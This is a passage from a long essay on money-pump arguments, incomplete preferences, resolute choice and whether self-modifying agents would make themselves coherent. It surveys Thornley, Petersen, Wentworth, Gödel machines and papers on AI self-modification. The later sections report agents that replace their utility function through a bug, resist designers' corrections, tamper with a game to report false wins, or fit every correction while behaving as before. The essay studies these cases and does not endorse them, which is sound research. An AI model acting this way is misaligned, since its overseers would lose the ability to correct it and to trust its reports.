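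Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap one axiom at a time. The most thorough attempt is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). These arguments depend on assumptions about how an agent behaves when it faces a series of choices, so they aren't theorems. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The simple pump against circular preferences works without that assumption, but most of the rest of his case depends on it.

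### Options left unranked

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may not have ranked them. We can tell which by slightly improving one option. If a person is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot will make them prefer it. In Thornley's example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. They may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case, their preferences are incomplete, even though they will end up choosing something.

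In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but does not rank B against either.

| Step | The agent has | A trader offers | Why the agent may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (egg and dollar) | B (album) | It does not prefer A to B |
| 2 | B (album) | A− (egg) | It does not prefer B to A− |

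If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with the egg when it could have had the egg and the dollar. It has followed a dominated strategy, even if it knew both offers in advance.

The weakness of this pump is that the agent's preferences allow it to accept the trades but don't require it to. Philosophers call such a pump non-forcing. The owner of the egg can refuse either trade without acting against any preference, whereas the driver in the Bay Area preferred each city to the last and would have acted against its preferences by stopping.

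Thornley proposed a rule that blocks this exploitation: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once the agent has traded the egg and dollar for the album, the rule forbids it to trade the album for the egg alone, because that is worse than the egg and dollar it turned down. Keeping the album doesn't conflict with the agent's preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

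Thornley gave a short proof that the rule never makes an agent take an option it likes less, provided the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own choices. If the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, the rule can make it choose the less preferred option only if Y is worse than X, and therefore forbidden, and Z is worse than Y. Z is then also worse than X, because strict preferences are transitive. Since every option left after turning down X was worse than X, an agent with foresight would have taken X.

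An agent that did not foresee the offers can still end up with something worse than it gave up. The same can happen to an expected utility maximiser if it swaps a good hotel room for a voucher and then learns that the voucher has expired. The loss comes from the agent's lack of information, and completing its preferences would not have prevented it.

Credences can be incomplete too. An agent might think that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6 and have no view on where. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that if an agent satisfies a standard list of axioms except completeness, we can describe it with a set of expected utility calculations instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only when the first has higher expected utility on every calculation in the set.

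This agent will pay any price below 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, sell one at any price above 0.60, and do neither at prices in between. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. Every bet it accepts has a positive expected value at a credence of 0.5, so any collection of those bets does too, and a collection with a positive expected value can't lose money both if it rains and if it doesn't.

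An agent with a range of credences might still miss a sure gain. Suppose somebody offers it a rain ticket at 0.45 and then a dry-weather ticket at 0.45, and it doesn't prefer buying either one to declining. Together the tickets cost 0.90 and pay 1.00 whatever the weather. If the agent considers each offer separately and declines whenever it has no preference, it misses the gain of 0.10. It would buy both tickets if it considered the offers together, because the pair is worth buying on every credence in its range.

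Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) draws a precise distinction between unexploitable and opportunistic agents. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if, in addition, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to do so. When outcomes are certain, an agent with incomplete preferences can be unexploitable without looking beyond its next choice, as long as its preferences contain no cycle with at least one strict preference.

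To be opportunistic, the agent has to plan. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans at each step. It sets aside every plan it now considers worse than another, then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another at an earlier step. After the agent swaps the egg and dollar for the album, keeping the album and trading it for the plain egg both look acceptable. But at the start, ending up with the plain egg was worse than keeping the egg and dollar, so the agent rejects that plan.

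Petersen proved that an agent following this rule is safe from exploitation when it knows exactly what each choice leads to. The result extends to uncertain outcomes, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, it is safe even without that condition. Its preferences remain incomplete throughout.

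### The pizza contract

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined an agent that would not trade a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, or the reverse. Nobody can money-pump it, but its preferences don't fit a utility function over toppings. He argued that we can view any such system as a committee of expected utility maximisers, each with a veto. His main example was a financial market.

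Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that a committee of this kind has a reason to complete its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John's utilities are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. David's are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most.

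A simplified version shows how they can gain. John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will then receive a single offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they have, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
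|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both vetoes | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| With the contract | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and turns some of the chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni, which both of them wanted. The committee now trades as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

The contract doesn't always work as it stands. If pepperoni is three times as likely to be on offer as anchovy, David gives up too much anchovy, and his expected utility falls from 2.375 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David give up his veto at random, in only one case out of three. The chance of anchovy then stays at 50%, and each party gains 0.125.

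*Why Not Subagents?* generalises the trick. Whenever an agent prefers A to B but does not rank C against either, some randomised contract shifts probability from B to A without changing the chance of C. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups that the agent can rank, and a utility function can represent its preferences. The agent should therefore keep signing contracts until a utility function describes its preferences.

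Wentworth and Lorell stated the assumptions behind this result. John and David consider only the immediate swap when they vote on it, but they look ahead when they sign the contract. They agree on how likely each offer is. Every offer applies to whatever pizza they have, so they never accept a worse pizza in order to trade it for a better one later. The bargaining must also succeed. Wentworth and Lorell suggested ways to relax some of these assumptions but did not work them out.

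Thornley objected to the veto itself. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to stay where it is whenever it has no preference, and the loss in the example comes from that habit. The numbers support him. There are four plans, since the agent can use or drop each of the two vetoes. A single agent with the same incomplete preferences that compared these plans in advance would reject the plan of using both, because dropping both is better for David and for John. It would still have three plans to choose from:

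| Plan | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drop both vetoes | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Drop only John's veto | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| Drop only David's veto | 2.00 | 2.25 |

None of these plans is better than another by both standards. The agent has avoided the loss without deciding how much anchovy matters compared with pepperoni.

But Wentworth had a good reply to Petersen. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. An agent that picks the first plan in the table trades exactly as the committee did under the contract. In Wentworth's view, Petersen's agent still completes its preferences, and does so when it chooses a plan. Someone who wants to know what an AI system will do has little reason to care that it could have picked another plan.

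Petersen's article had already addressed a similar worry with the example of a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay and may go to the water next time. The difference can also appear when new options arise. Suppose the owner of the egg sometimes takes the egg and a dollar and sometimes the album. If we conclude that it values these options equally, we would predict that it always takes the album and a dollar over the egg and a dollar. But if it doesn't rank the original options, it may still take the egg and a dollar.

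Options the agent didn't anticipate can force it to settle some comparisons, because its earlier choices rule out anything worse than what it gave up. Petersen showed that this has a limit when the choices don't involve chance. If we sort the options into groups so that the agent can rank options within a group but not across groups, at least one option from each group remains open to it. For example, if the groups are egg options and album options, the agent never has to decide between the best egg option and the best album option.

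Petersen's argument is stronger on the question of loss. An agent that plans this way accepts no sure losses and misses no sure gains, so it has no vulnerability for a contract to remove. Wentworth's objection is about what an observer would see, since an agent that chose a plan for its whole life on the first day might look just like an expected utility maximiser.

### Independence and keeping to a plan

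Violations of independence are easier to exploit. In the Allais puzzle, many people prefer a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets out of 100 to one that pays $2,400 on 34. Suppose one of these people would also take $2,400 for certain over a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. The first pair of lotteries is the second pair with 66 losing tickets added to each option, so by the independence axiom the person's preference should be the same in both.

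A trader can exploit the change with a draw in two stages:

1. The agent has a lottery that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. It pays $1 to swap this for a lottery that pays $2,500 on tickets 1 to 33.
2. An official announces whether the winning ticket is among the first 34. If it isn't, the agent wins nothing and is $1 worse off.
3. If it is, the agent has a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. It pays another $1 to swap this for $2,400.

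If the agent had kept its original lottery, it would have ended up with $2,400 or nothing. After trading, it ends up with $2,398 or a loss of $1, so it is worse off whichever ticket wins.

An agent that foresees the swap in step 3 won't pay for the one in step 1, so the trader needs a different approach. The agent now starts with the $2,500 lottery, and the trader announces that if the winning ticket is among the first 34, the agent may take $2,400 instead. The agent predicts that it would take the money, so its lottery has in effect become the one that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets. It likes that lottery less, so it pays the trader $1 to withdraw the offer. But it could have kept the $2,500 lottery for free by turning the offer down when it came.

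An agent that can rely on itself to refuse the offer is safe from both pumps. It decides at the start to keep the $2,500 lottery whatever happens, and does so. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The agent picks the plan it likes best at the outset and carries it out, even if a later step looks worse than the alternative when the time comes. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, see this as acting against a present preference for the sake of a plan. Others think having the plan gives the agent a reason to prefer the later step.

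The economist Mark Machina had argued along similar lines in 1989. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another one. If she agreed, she would have to toss again every time the coin landed. She can sensibly reply that he has had his chance. The risk she took still matters to her after the coin has landed, so her preferences differ from those she would have had without a toss.

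Gustafsson rejects resolute choice in his book. He holds that the rational choice at any point in a series depends only on what the agent can still bring about. Once the official has announced that the winning ticket is among the first 34, the other 66 tickets can't affect anything. On this view, an agent that would take $2,400 if it had reached the same choice by another route has no good reason to refuse it now.

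This is a serious objection to resolute choice as a theory of rationality, and Machina's example of the mother shows why people disagree about it. But the objection doesn't show that the resolute agent loses anything to the trader, and Omohundro's argument was about losses. If an agent keeps its money by behaving in a way that Gustafsson considers irrational, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to stop.

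Keeping to a plan may be difficult for people, who often abandon their plans when tempted. An agent that can rewrite its own program could make itself refuse the $2,400, which would be a much smaller change than replacing its attitude to risk. But when the time comes to refuse, it can rewrite its program again and take the money. To prevent this, it has to make the first change impossible or difficult to reverse, and then it is stuck with the plan if circumstances change in a way it did not foresee.

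### A fixed price for any risk

Nobody has found a sure loss for an agent that violates only continuity. Such an agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but consider C so terrible that it would choose B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. In symbols, B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1.

Now let A− be A minus a penny, and assume that the agent still prefers A− to B. Since it prefers B to every gamble between A and C, it also prefers A− to every such gamble. If it has a gamble with a 10% risk of C, it will therefore pay a penny to have A for certain. It will pay the same penny to remove any smaller risk of C, even one in a billion.

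The agent gets something for each penny it pays, although most people would think it foolish to keep paying at some point. Paying leaves the agent a penny worse off if the gamble would have led to A, but far better off if it would have led to C, the outcome it most wanted to avoid. This is not a money pump, because a money pump must leave the agent worse off in every case.

Repeating the offer doesn't turn it into a pump, because the trader needs a new risk of C each time. A trader who could create such risks at will might take everything the agent has, but that would be extortion, which also works on agents that satisfy all four axioms. An agent with a limited number of pennies would also look for the best use of them, so it would not spend one to remove a one-in-a-billion risk if the same penny could remove a one-in-a-thousand risk.

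In the early 1950s the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent satisfying every axiom except continuity gives each outcome a list of utilities instead of just one. It compares these lists in order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. The agent above first minimises the chance of C, and considers everything else only to break ties. It is close to being an expected utility maximiser, but no single number can express how bad C is.

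### Behaviour and the preferences behind it

In each test so far, we have assumed that we know what the agent prefers. Shah argues that if we have only its behaviour to go on, coherence rules out nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example is a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We can assign a utility of 1 to the exact twitches it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. The creature then maximises expected utility perfectly under this function, although it pursues nothing we would recognise as a goal.

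We can explain away the Bay Area driver's behavior in the same way, since the driver may have wanted to visit the cities in that order. The axioms constrain an agent only after we have decided which differences between outcomes it cares about.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that an observer can always invent a utility function that fits the twitching creature's behaviour, but denied that this makes the creature coherent. Coherence depends on whether the creature's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. If its urges work against each other, and it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so even though the invented utility function fits its behaviour.

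In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program shops for a gym membership. It agrees to a basic membership at $5 a week, then to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it chooses by weighing money against a better membership, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

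Her other example involves no purchases. Two parked cars each contain a couple. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and we should expect their car to move eventually.

Grace also thought that agents that resolve such conflicts would usually end up with a more consistent version of their earlier preferences. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones would probably settle on about twelve, and would be much less likely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. If it really does value red balls more on Tuesdays, it is already coherent and has no internal pressure to change.

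This reply relies on internal preferences, which are hard to define. Grace suggested that an internal preference might be whatever tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across many circumstances, but said she was unsure. This definition still depends on behaviour, though in more circumstances, and Shah's utility function can cover as many circumstances as we like. The example of the two cars offers a better answer for systems with identifiable parts that push in different directions, but that answer is much harder to apply to a system whose workings nobody understands.

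Shah accepted much of Grace's argument. He agreed that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things has reason to pursue them more consistently, but he objected to the idea that intelligence alone guarantees that a system cares about anything. Coherence also doesn't determine what a system cares about. A trading program could have a utility function that gives 1 for copying what the most profitable trader would do when that is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. It would pass up illegal profits without violating any axiom, because its utility function doesn't reward them.

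### Agents with nothing left to repair

Circular preferences and credences that break the rules of probability are still vulnerabilities. An agent with either can end up with a sure loss by doing what its preferences or beliefs recommend. It can limit the damage with a rule, such as never paying to return to a city it has left, but it then overrides a preference it still has.

An agent with unranked options can avoid both sure losses and missed gains if it remembers what it has turned down and compares plans before it acts. It can do this without overriding any of its preferences or ever becoming an expected utility maximiser. An agent that breaks the independence axiom can be just as safe if it reliably carries out its plans. An agent that would give up anything to reduce the risk of some catastrophe doesn't need protection from money pumps, because no one has found a money pump that works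 on such an agent.

These agents do need certain abilities, including a memory of the options they have turned down. If the owner of the egg forgets that it once had a dollar as well, the trader can take the dollar. The agent could repair this vulnerability by keeping a record of the options it has turned down, or by deciding how many dollars a wedding album is worth and so completing its preferences. Completing its preferences would change what it wants, while keeping a record would not, so an agent that cares about its present goals has a reason to choose the record if that would be enough.

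## Whether an incoherent agent would want the repair

An agent can keep a record of refused options without changing its preferences, but to repair circular preferences it has to give up at least one of them. Omohundro's argument requires the agent to want this change by the standards it already has, which include the preference it would lose.

### Which preference to drop

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Of the six ways to rank the three options without ties, three keep two of these preferences and reverse the third, while the other three keep only one. An agent that wants to reverse as few preferences as possible still has three rankings to choose from.

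| New ranking, best first | Preference it reverses | What the agent picks from all three |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | A |
| B, C, A | A over B | B |
| C, A, B | B over C | C |

The agent might try to choose a ranking by its results. If all three options will be available, it will end up with whichever one its ranking puts first. It prefers A to B, so it prefers a ranking that puts A first to one that puts B first. It also prefers B to C and C to A, so its preferences among rankings form the same cycle as its preferences among options. If each rewrite used up resources, the agent could exhaust them by repairing itself over and over.

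The agent could also delete one preference instead of reversing it, leaving that pair of options unranked. This would break the circle, but it would still have to decide which of the three preferences to delete.

The strength of the preferences does not settle which repair to make. Say the agent would pay up to 5 units to swap B for A, 3 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap A for C. It could drop the weakest preference and keep the other two prices, which makes A worth 8 units more than C. Or it could lower all three prices by 3, which makes A worth 2 units more than B, and B and C equally good. Both repairs change the three prices by a total of 9 units, so the agent can't choose between them by minimizing the total change. Yet the resulting agents differ, since the first would pay up to 3 units to swap C for B and the second would pay nothing.

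Grace suspected that there may be no right way for an agent to correct its own incoherent preferences, and that what it does will depend on its design. An agent whose choices come from noisy feelings about each option could average those feelings over many occasions to get a ranking, but an agent that stores a separate rule for every pair of options could not use this method. Grace also doubted that a truly incoherent agent should necessarily want to reform by its own standards, although she guessed that such agents often do want to in practice.

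### A successor that pays for the wrong thing

Bales described how a repair can look like a mistake to the agent that makes it. The agent with the circular preferences builds a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor prefers A to C, so it will pay to swap C for A. If it starts with C and 12 units, it may end up with A and 11 units. But its maker prefers C to A, so by the maker's standards the successor has paid a unit to make things worse, which is what Omohundro meant by a vulnerability.

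The case assumes that the maker cares which option comes about, regardless of which agent brings it about. If so, every ranking in the table creates the same problem for a different pair of options.

The successor's unwanted payments are limited, though. At 1 unit a trade, it can pay to go from C to B and from B to A, and then it stops with 10 units left. The unrepaired agent keeps trading until all 12 are gone. If the maker cares about the units and expects to meet a trader with a money pump, it has a good reason to build the successor. But a maker that expects only a single choice between A and C has a reason not to, because the successor will choose the option its maker likes less. Omohundro counted the chance that an exploiter will turn up as a reason for repair, but an agent uncertain about its future may also never meet one, and then the preference it dropped could have served it better.

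Armstrong and colleagues raise a broader worry in *AI prediction case study 5*. An expected utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that did not start with a utility function may not know everything it values, so it could permanently lose some of its values when it writes one. For example, a program that runs a library might order books based on their price and how often people borrow them, but also habitually keep old parish records that nobody borrows, even though its stated aims don't mention them. If it turns those aims into a utility function, it will throw the records away to free shelf space, and the new function will give it no reason to want them back.

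The worry is greatest for an agent that understands itself poorly, as an incoherent agent may well do. Armstrong and colleagues also observe that many people make no effort to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. They quote the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people more fit to act for Satan. One reader objected that people who give up some of their reasoning ability for pleasure are not a counterexample, since reasoning is only a means to what they want. This is a fair reply about people who drink too much, but it is less convincing about Cotton, who feared that better reasoning would change what people wanted.

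### Preferences outside the circle

An agent has a better reason to change if some of its preferences are not part of the conflict. The assistant program that wastes a dollar a week on a gym membership is inconsistent about what a better membership is worth, but it always prefers more money to less. Grace argued that this steady preference gives the program a reason to change the policy that wastes money.

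The preference for money can give the program a good reason to repair itself without giving it a good reason to prefer one repair to another. A program that valued the morning classes at a steady $1 a week would keep the basic membership and refuse the $2 upgrade. One that valued them at a steady $3 would buy the upgrade and refuse to give up the classes for a $1 discount. Neither would end up with the evening membership at $6.

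Most agents that could run into money pumps want to keep their resources, so this reply covers many cases. But it assumes that the agent can judge a whole series of purchases. An agent that only compares the two options in front of it never chooses between completing the cycle of purchases and staying where it is, so its preference for money can't lead it to reject the cycle.

Other people may want the repair when the agent does not. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be content with its preferences, but the two of you have done worse than you could have, so you have a reason to change it.

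### Proving a rewrite before making it

Even an agent that wants a repair needs some assurance that the rewrite will not do more harm than good. The strictest safeguard comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 paper *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber's overview of AI research, *2006* (2007), describes the parts of the machine. The machine's original code contains a utility function, such as expected total reward, and axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and whatever the designer knows about the environment. A proof searcher goes through pairs of programs and proofs. When it finds a proof that using the paired program to rewrite the code will increase utility, the machine makes the rewrite. The new code may even remove the proof searcher.

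The machine must prove that rewriting its code now is more useful than continuing to search for something better, not just that the new code is better than the old. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine will not accept a small improvement when it should have waited for a larger one.

The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. If they left out the possibility of a very large number, as the software on the Ariane 5 did, the machine might prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful. It will also miss any improvement it can't prove useful, which could be most improvements to complicated programs in an uncertain world.

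Before a Gödel machine changes itself, it has to prove that the change will raise its utility. An agent with circular preferences can't do this because it has no utility function. It could prove that the ranking that leads to A is better than the one that leads to B, that B's is better than C's, and that C's is better than A's, so none of the three would be best. If a designer gave the agent a utility function to make the proof possible, the designer would already have repaired the circular preferences.

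### Judging the future by present goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which agents could have an unlimited ability to rewrite themselves without harming their original goals. At each step, an agent in the model chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The paper compares three types of agent, which differ in how they estimate the value of a rewrite.

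Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. To put numbers on the example, suppose the agent values a reward at 0.9 times the same reward one step earlier. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. If the agent keeps playing as it does now, it will average 0.5 a step, for a total of 5. If it makes the change, it will have no reason to play well and its rewards from chess will average 0.1, for a total of 1.

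| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The policy it will have | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, because it counts the satisfaction its future self will report. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the change will affect how it plays, so it sees no difference and may make the change by accident. The realistic agent recognises that the change would make its future self play badly, judges this by its current utility function, and doesn't make the change.

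Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function. They proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts is equally good by its original standards in the situations it actually reaches. The designer does not have to punish rewrites, so the agent can still make useful ones, such as one that makes its code run faster.

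The realistic agent has drawbacks of its own. It will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility in the short run. And the theorem does not rule out that the agent will tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

The proof also assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility. If the agent's preferences are circular instead, Bales's successor pays for the wrong thing by the agent's present standards. Omohundro expected AI systems both to preserve their goals and to make themselves coherent, but these aims conflict for this agent. The more strictly it judges a successor by its present preferences, the less willing it should be to drop any of them.

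### How small errors grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when an agent's initial choice, including its choice of policy for the next step, is slightly worse than the best one. It measures this shortfall, ε, in expected utility, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

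Discounting means the error can grow over time. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the start, so an agent with a tolerance of ε can make a rewrite that leads to that loss if γᵗ⁻¹ × δ is at most ε. The largest possible loss, measured at step t, is therefore ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a ceiling of 1/(1−γ), which is everything the agent could have earned from then on.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an initial error of 0.01, the ceiling is 10:

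| Step | Largest possible loss, measured at that step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 |
| 31 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. These errors do not grow in this way. For example, if the agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, its loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether or not it can modify itself. The agent never chooses a rewrite that it judges to be worse, and its judgments are nearly right, so it never chooses one that is much worse.

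These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not claim that every imperfect agent would decline so far. They assumed that the agent could make any rewrite at any time and that nobody would step in to correct it. An agent that really cares as little about the distant future as its discount factor implies has lost only 0.01 by its original standards. The result is more troubling for designers who care about the long run and built in discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

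An agent with structural flaws in its preferences seems likely to make imperfect choices about its own code too. Knowing that it is prone to error may not help, because it can make the same errors when reasoning about them.

### Rewrites that make learning harder

An agent might recover from a bad rewrite by learning from the results, but the rewrite may also damage its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) calls this the utility-learning tension. The agent accepts a change to itself because the change increases its utility, but that doesn't guarantee that the changed agent can still learn reliably.

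Reliable learning here means "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner uses examples to choose a model from a set of candidates. The set is PAC learnable if, for any accuracy and any level of confidence short of certainty, some finite number of examples is enough to reach both, wherever the examples come from. If the set is too flexible, no such number exists.

Curve fitting shows the problem. An agent can fit a straight line to 20 points with different horizontal positions and miss most of them by a little. If it then uses polynomials of higher and higher degree, each change improves its score on the data it has, until a polynomial of degree 19 passes exactly through all 20 points. But the agent could have fit any other heights at those positions just as well, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will predict the next point.

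According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the guarantee still holds only if a single limit on flexibility covers every set of models that the agent could reach by rewriting itself. The paper applies this condition to the training and feedback that people use to correct AI systems. Corrections are also a finite set of examples, so an agent that has become too flexible might fit every one and behave as before in all other cases.

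An agent that loses the guarantee can still learn, since very flexible models often predict well in practice. The guarantee also offers limited protection against exploitation, because it assumes that the examples come independently from one source. An opponent looking for weaknesses picks the cases that suit it, which may be ones where the agent has seen no examples.

### Passing goals to a successor

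For Salib, the main danger of self-improvement is that the improved system will not share the goals of the system that made it. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to make more of them. If it gives the new system a copy of its own scoring rule, and that rule counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Even a shared score may not help, because a system can learn to pursue something other than what its score measures. The original may have learned to value bending metal into clips. If its successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead, the original will consider the result a failure, even if the successor makes more clips.

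Salib's evidence that this happens includes an experiment with a program that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then gave the program twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all of them before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

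An AI system can't easily copy goals like these into a successor, because training spreads them across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Salib expects AI systems to become able to understand this risk first, then to improve themselves, and only later to control the result. He therefore predicts that they will hold off on improving themselves.

Readers of a shorter version of the paper replied that most ways of becoming more capable don't require a new mind. A system could run on faster processors, add memory, learn more about the world or build narrow tools. It could make copies of itself that are deleted when they finish a task, or change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib answered that the safer changes would probably bring smaller gains, and that a system whose goals had shifted would not want to restore the backup.

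Both sides have a point, but repairing incoherence is often more like making a small change than creating a new mind. Keeping a record of refused options only adds memory. Dropping a preference does change the agent's goals, but the agent can state the change in advance and check whether anything else has changed. To do this, it must be able to find and edit the preference, which is easy if it stores its preferences as a list. If they are spread across a neural network, it may have to retrain the whole network to remove one, and then Salib's concern about unintended changes applies in full.

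### When a refusal to trade pays

An agent that rewrites itself well may also come to look less rational from the outside, throwing away resources for no apparent reason. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a whole number of units out of 10. If the responder accepts, they split the units as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own units should accept an offer of 1, since 1 is better than 0. A proposer that cares only about its own units and knows this will offer 1 and keep 9.

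Now suppose the responder rewrites itself to refuse any offer below 4, and the proposer knows this. The proposer's best option is then to offer 4 and keep 6.

| What the responder does | What the proposer believes | Offer | Responder gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1 or more | Accepts 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Refuses less than 4 | Refuses less than 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Refuses less than 4 | Accepts 1 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
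| Accepts 1 or more | Refuses less than 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The responder gains 3 units from a rule that would make it turn down an offer of 3 units. To an observer who sees only the refusal, the rule looks like a vulnerability. But an agent that repaired it would earn 1 unit instead of 4. Like resolute choice, the rule benefits the agent only if the agent follows it when it applies.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that human emotions work in a similar way. People who get angry when treated unfairly will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, so others are less likely to cheat them. This works only if others can recognise the disposition. Frank thought that blushes and facial expressions help because they are hard to fake.

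In the game, a responder gets nothing if the proposer cannot see its rule, because the proposer offers 1 and the rule rejects it. If the proposer sees the rule with probability q, and offers 4 when it does, the responder earns 4q on average. A responder that accepts everything earns 1, so the rule is worth adopting only when q is above 1/4. A convincing bluff earns the same 4 units without the risk of getting nothing, so proposers have good reason to distrust a responder that merely claims to have such a rule.

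A group's reputation for refusing low offers does not by itself give an individual a reason to adopt the rule. If more than a third of responders refuse low offers and proposers can't tell which ones, a proposer does better by offering 4 to everyone. It then keeps 6 for certain, whereas an offer of 1 would earn it 9 less than two-thirds of the time. But responders that would have accepted 1 also receive 4, and they do better than the others whenever a proposer makes a low offer.

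Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results of this kind in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. They studied symmetric games, in which both players have the same options, so their results don't directly cover the ultimatum game. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, even if that means passing up material gains. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could get a higher material payoff by changing only its own action. A hidden willingness to give up resources therefore brings no material advantage in the long run.

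Software might meet the condition more easily than people can. Salib suggests that AI systems could show one another their plans or dispositions by exposing their code, provided the other side can understand it. But proposers can commit too. If a proposer first rewrites itself so that it never offers more than 1, and the responder can see this, the responder does best to accept. If both have already committed, neither gets anything.

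It is also hard for the proposer to trust a responder that can still rewrite itself, even if the responder shows its true code. To get an offer of 4, the responder has to convince the proposer that it can no longer change the rule.

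## What evolution repairs and what it leaves

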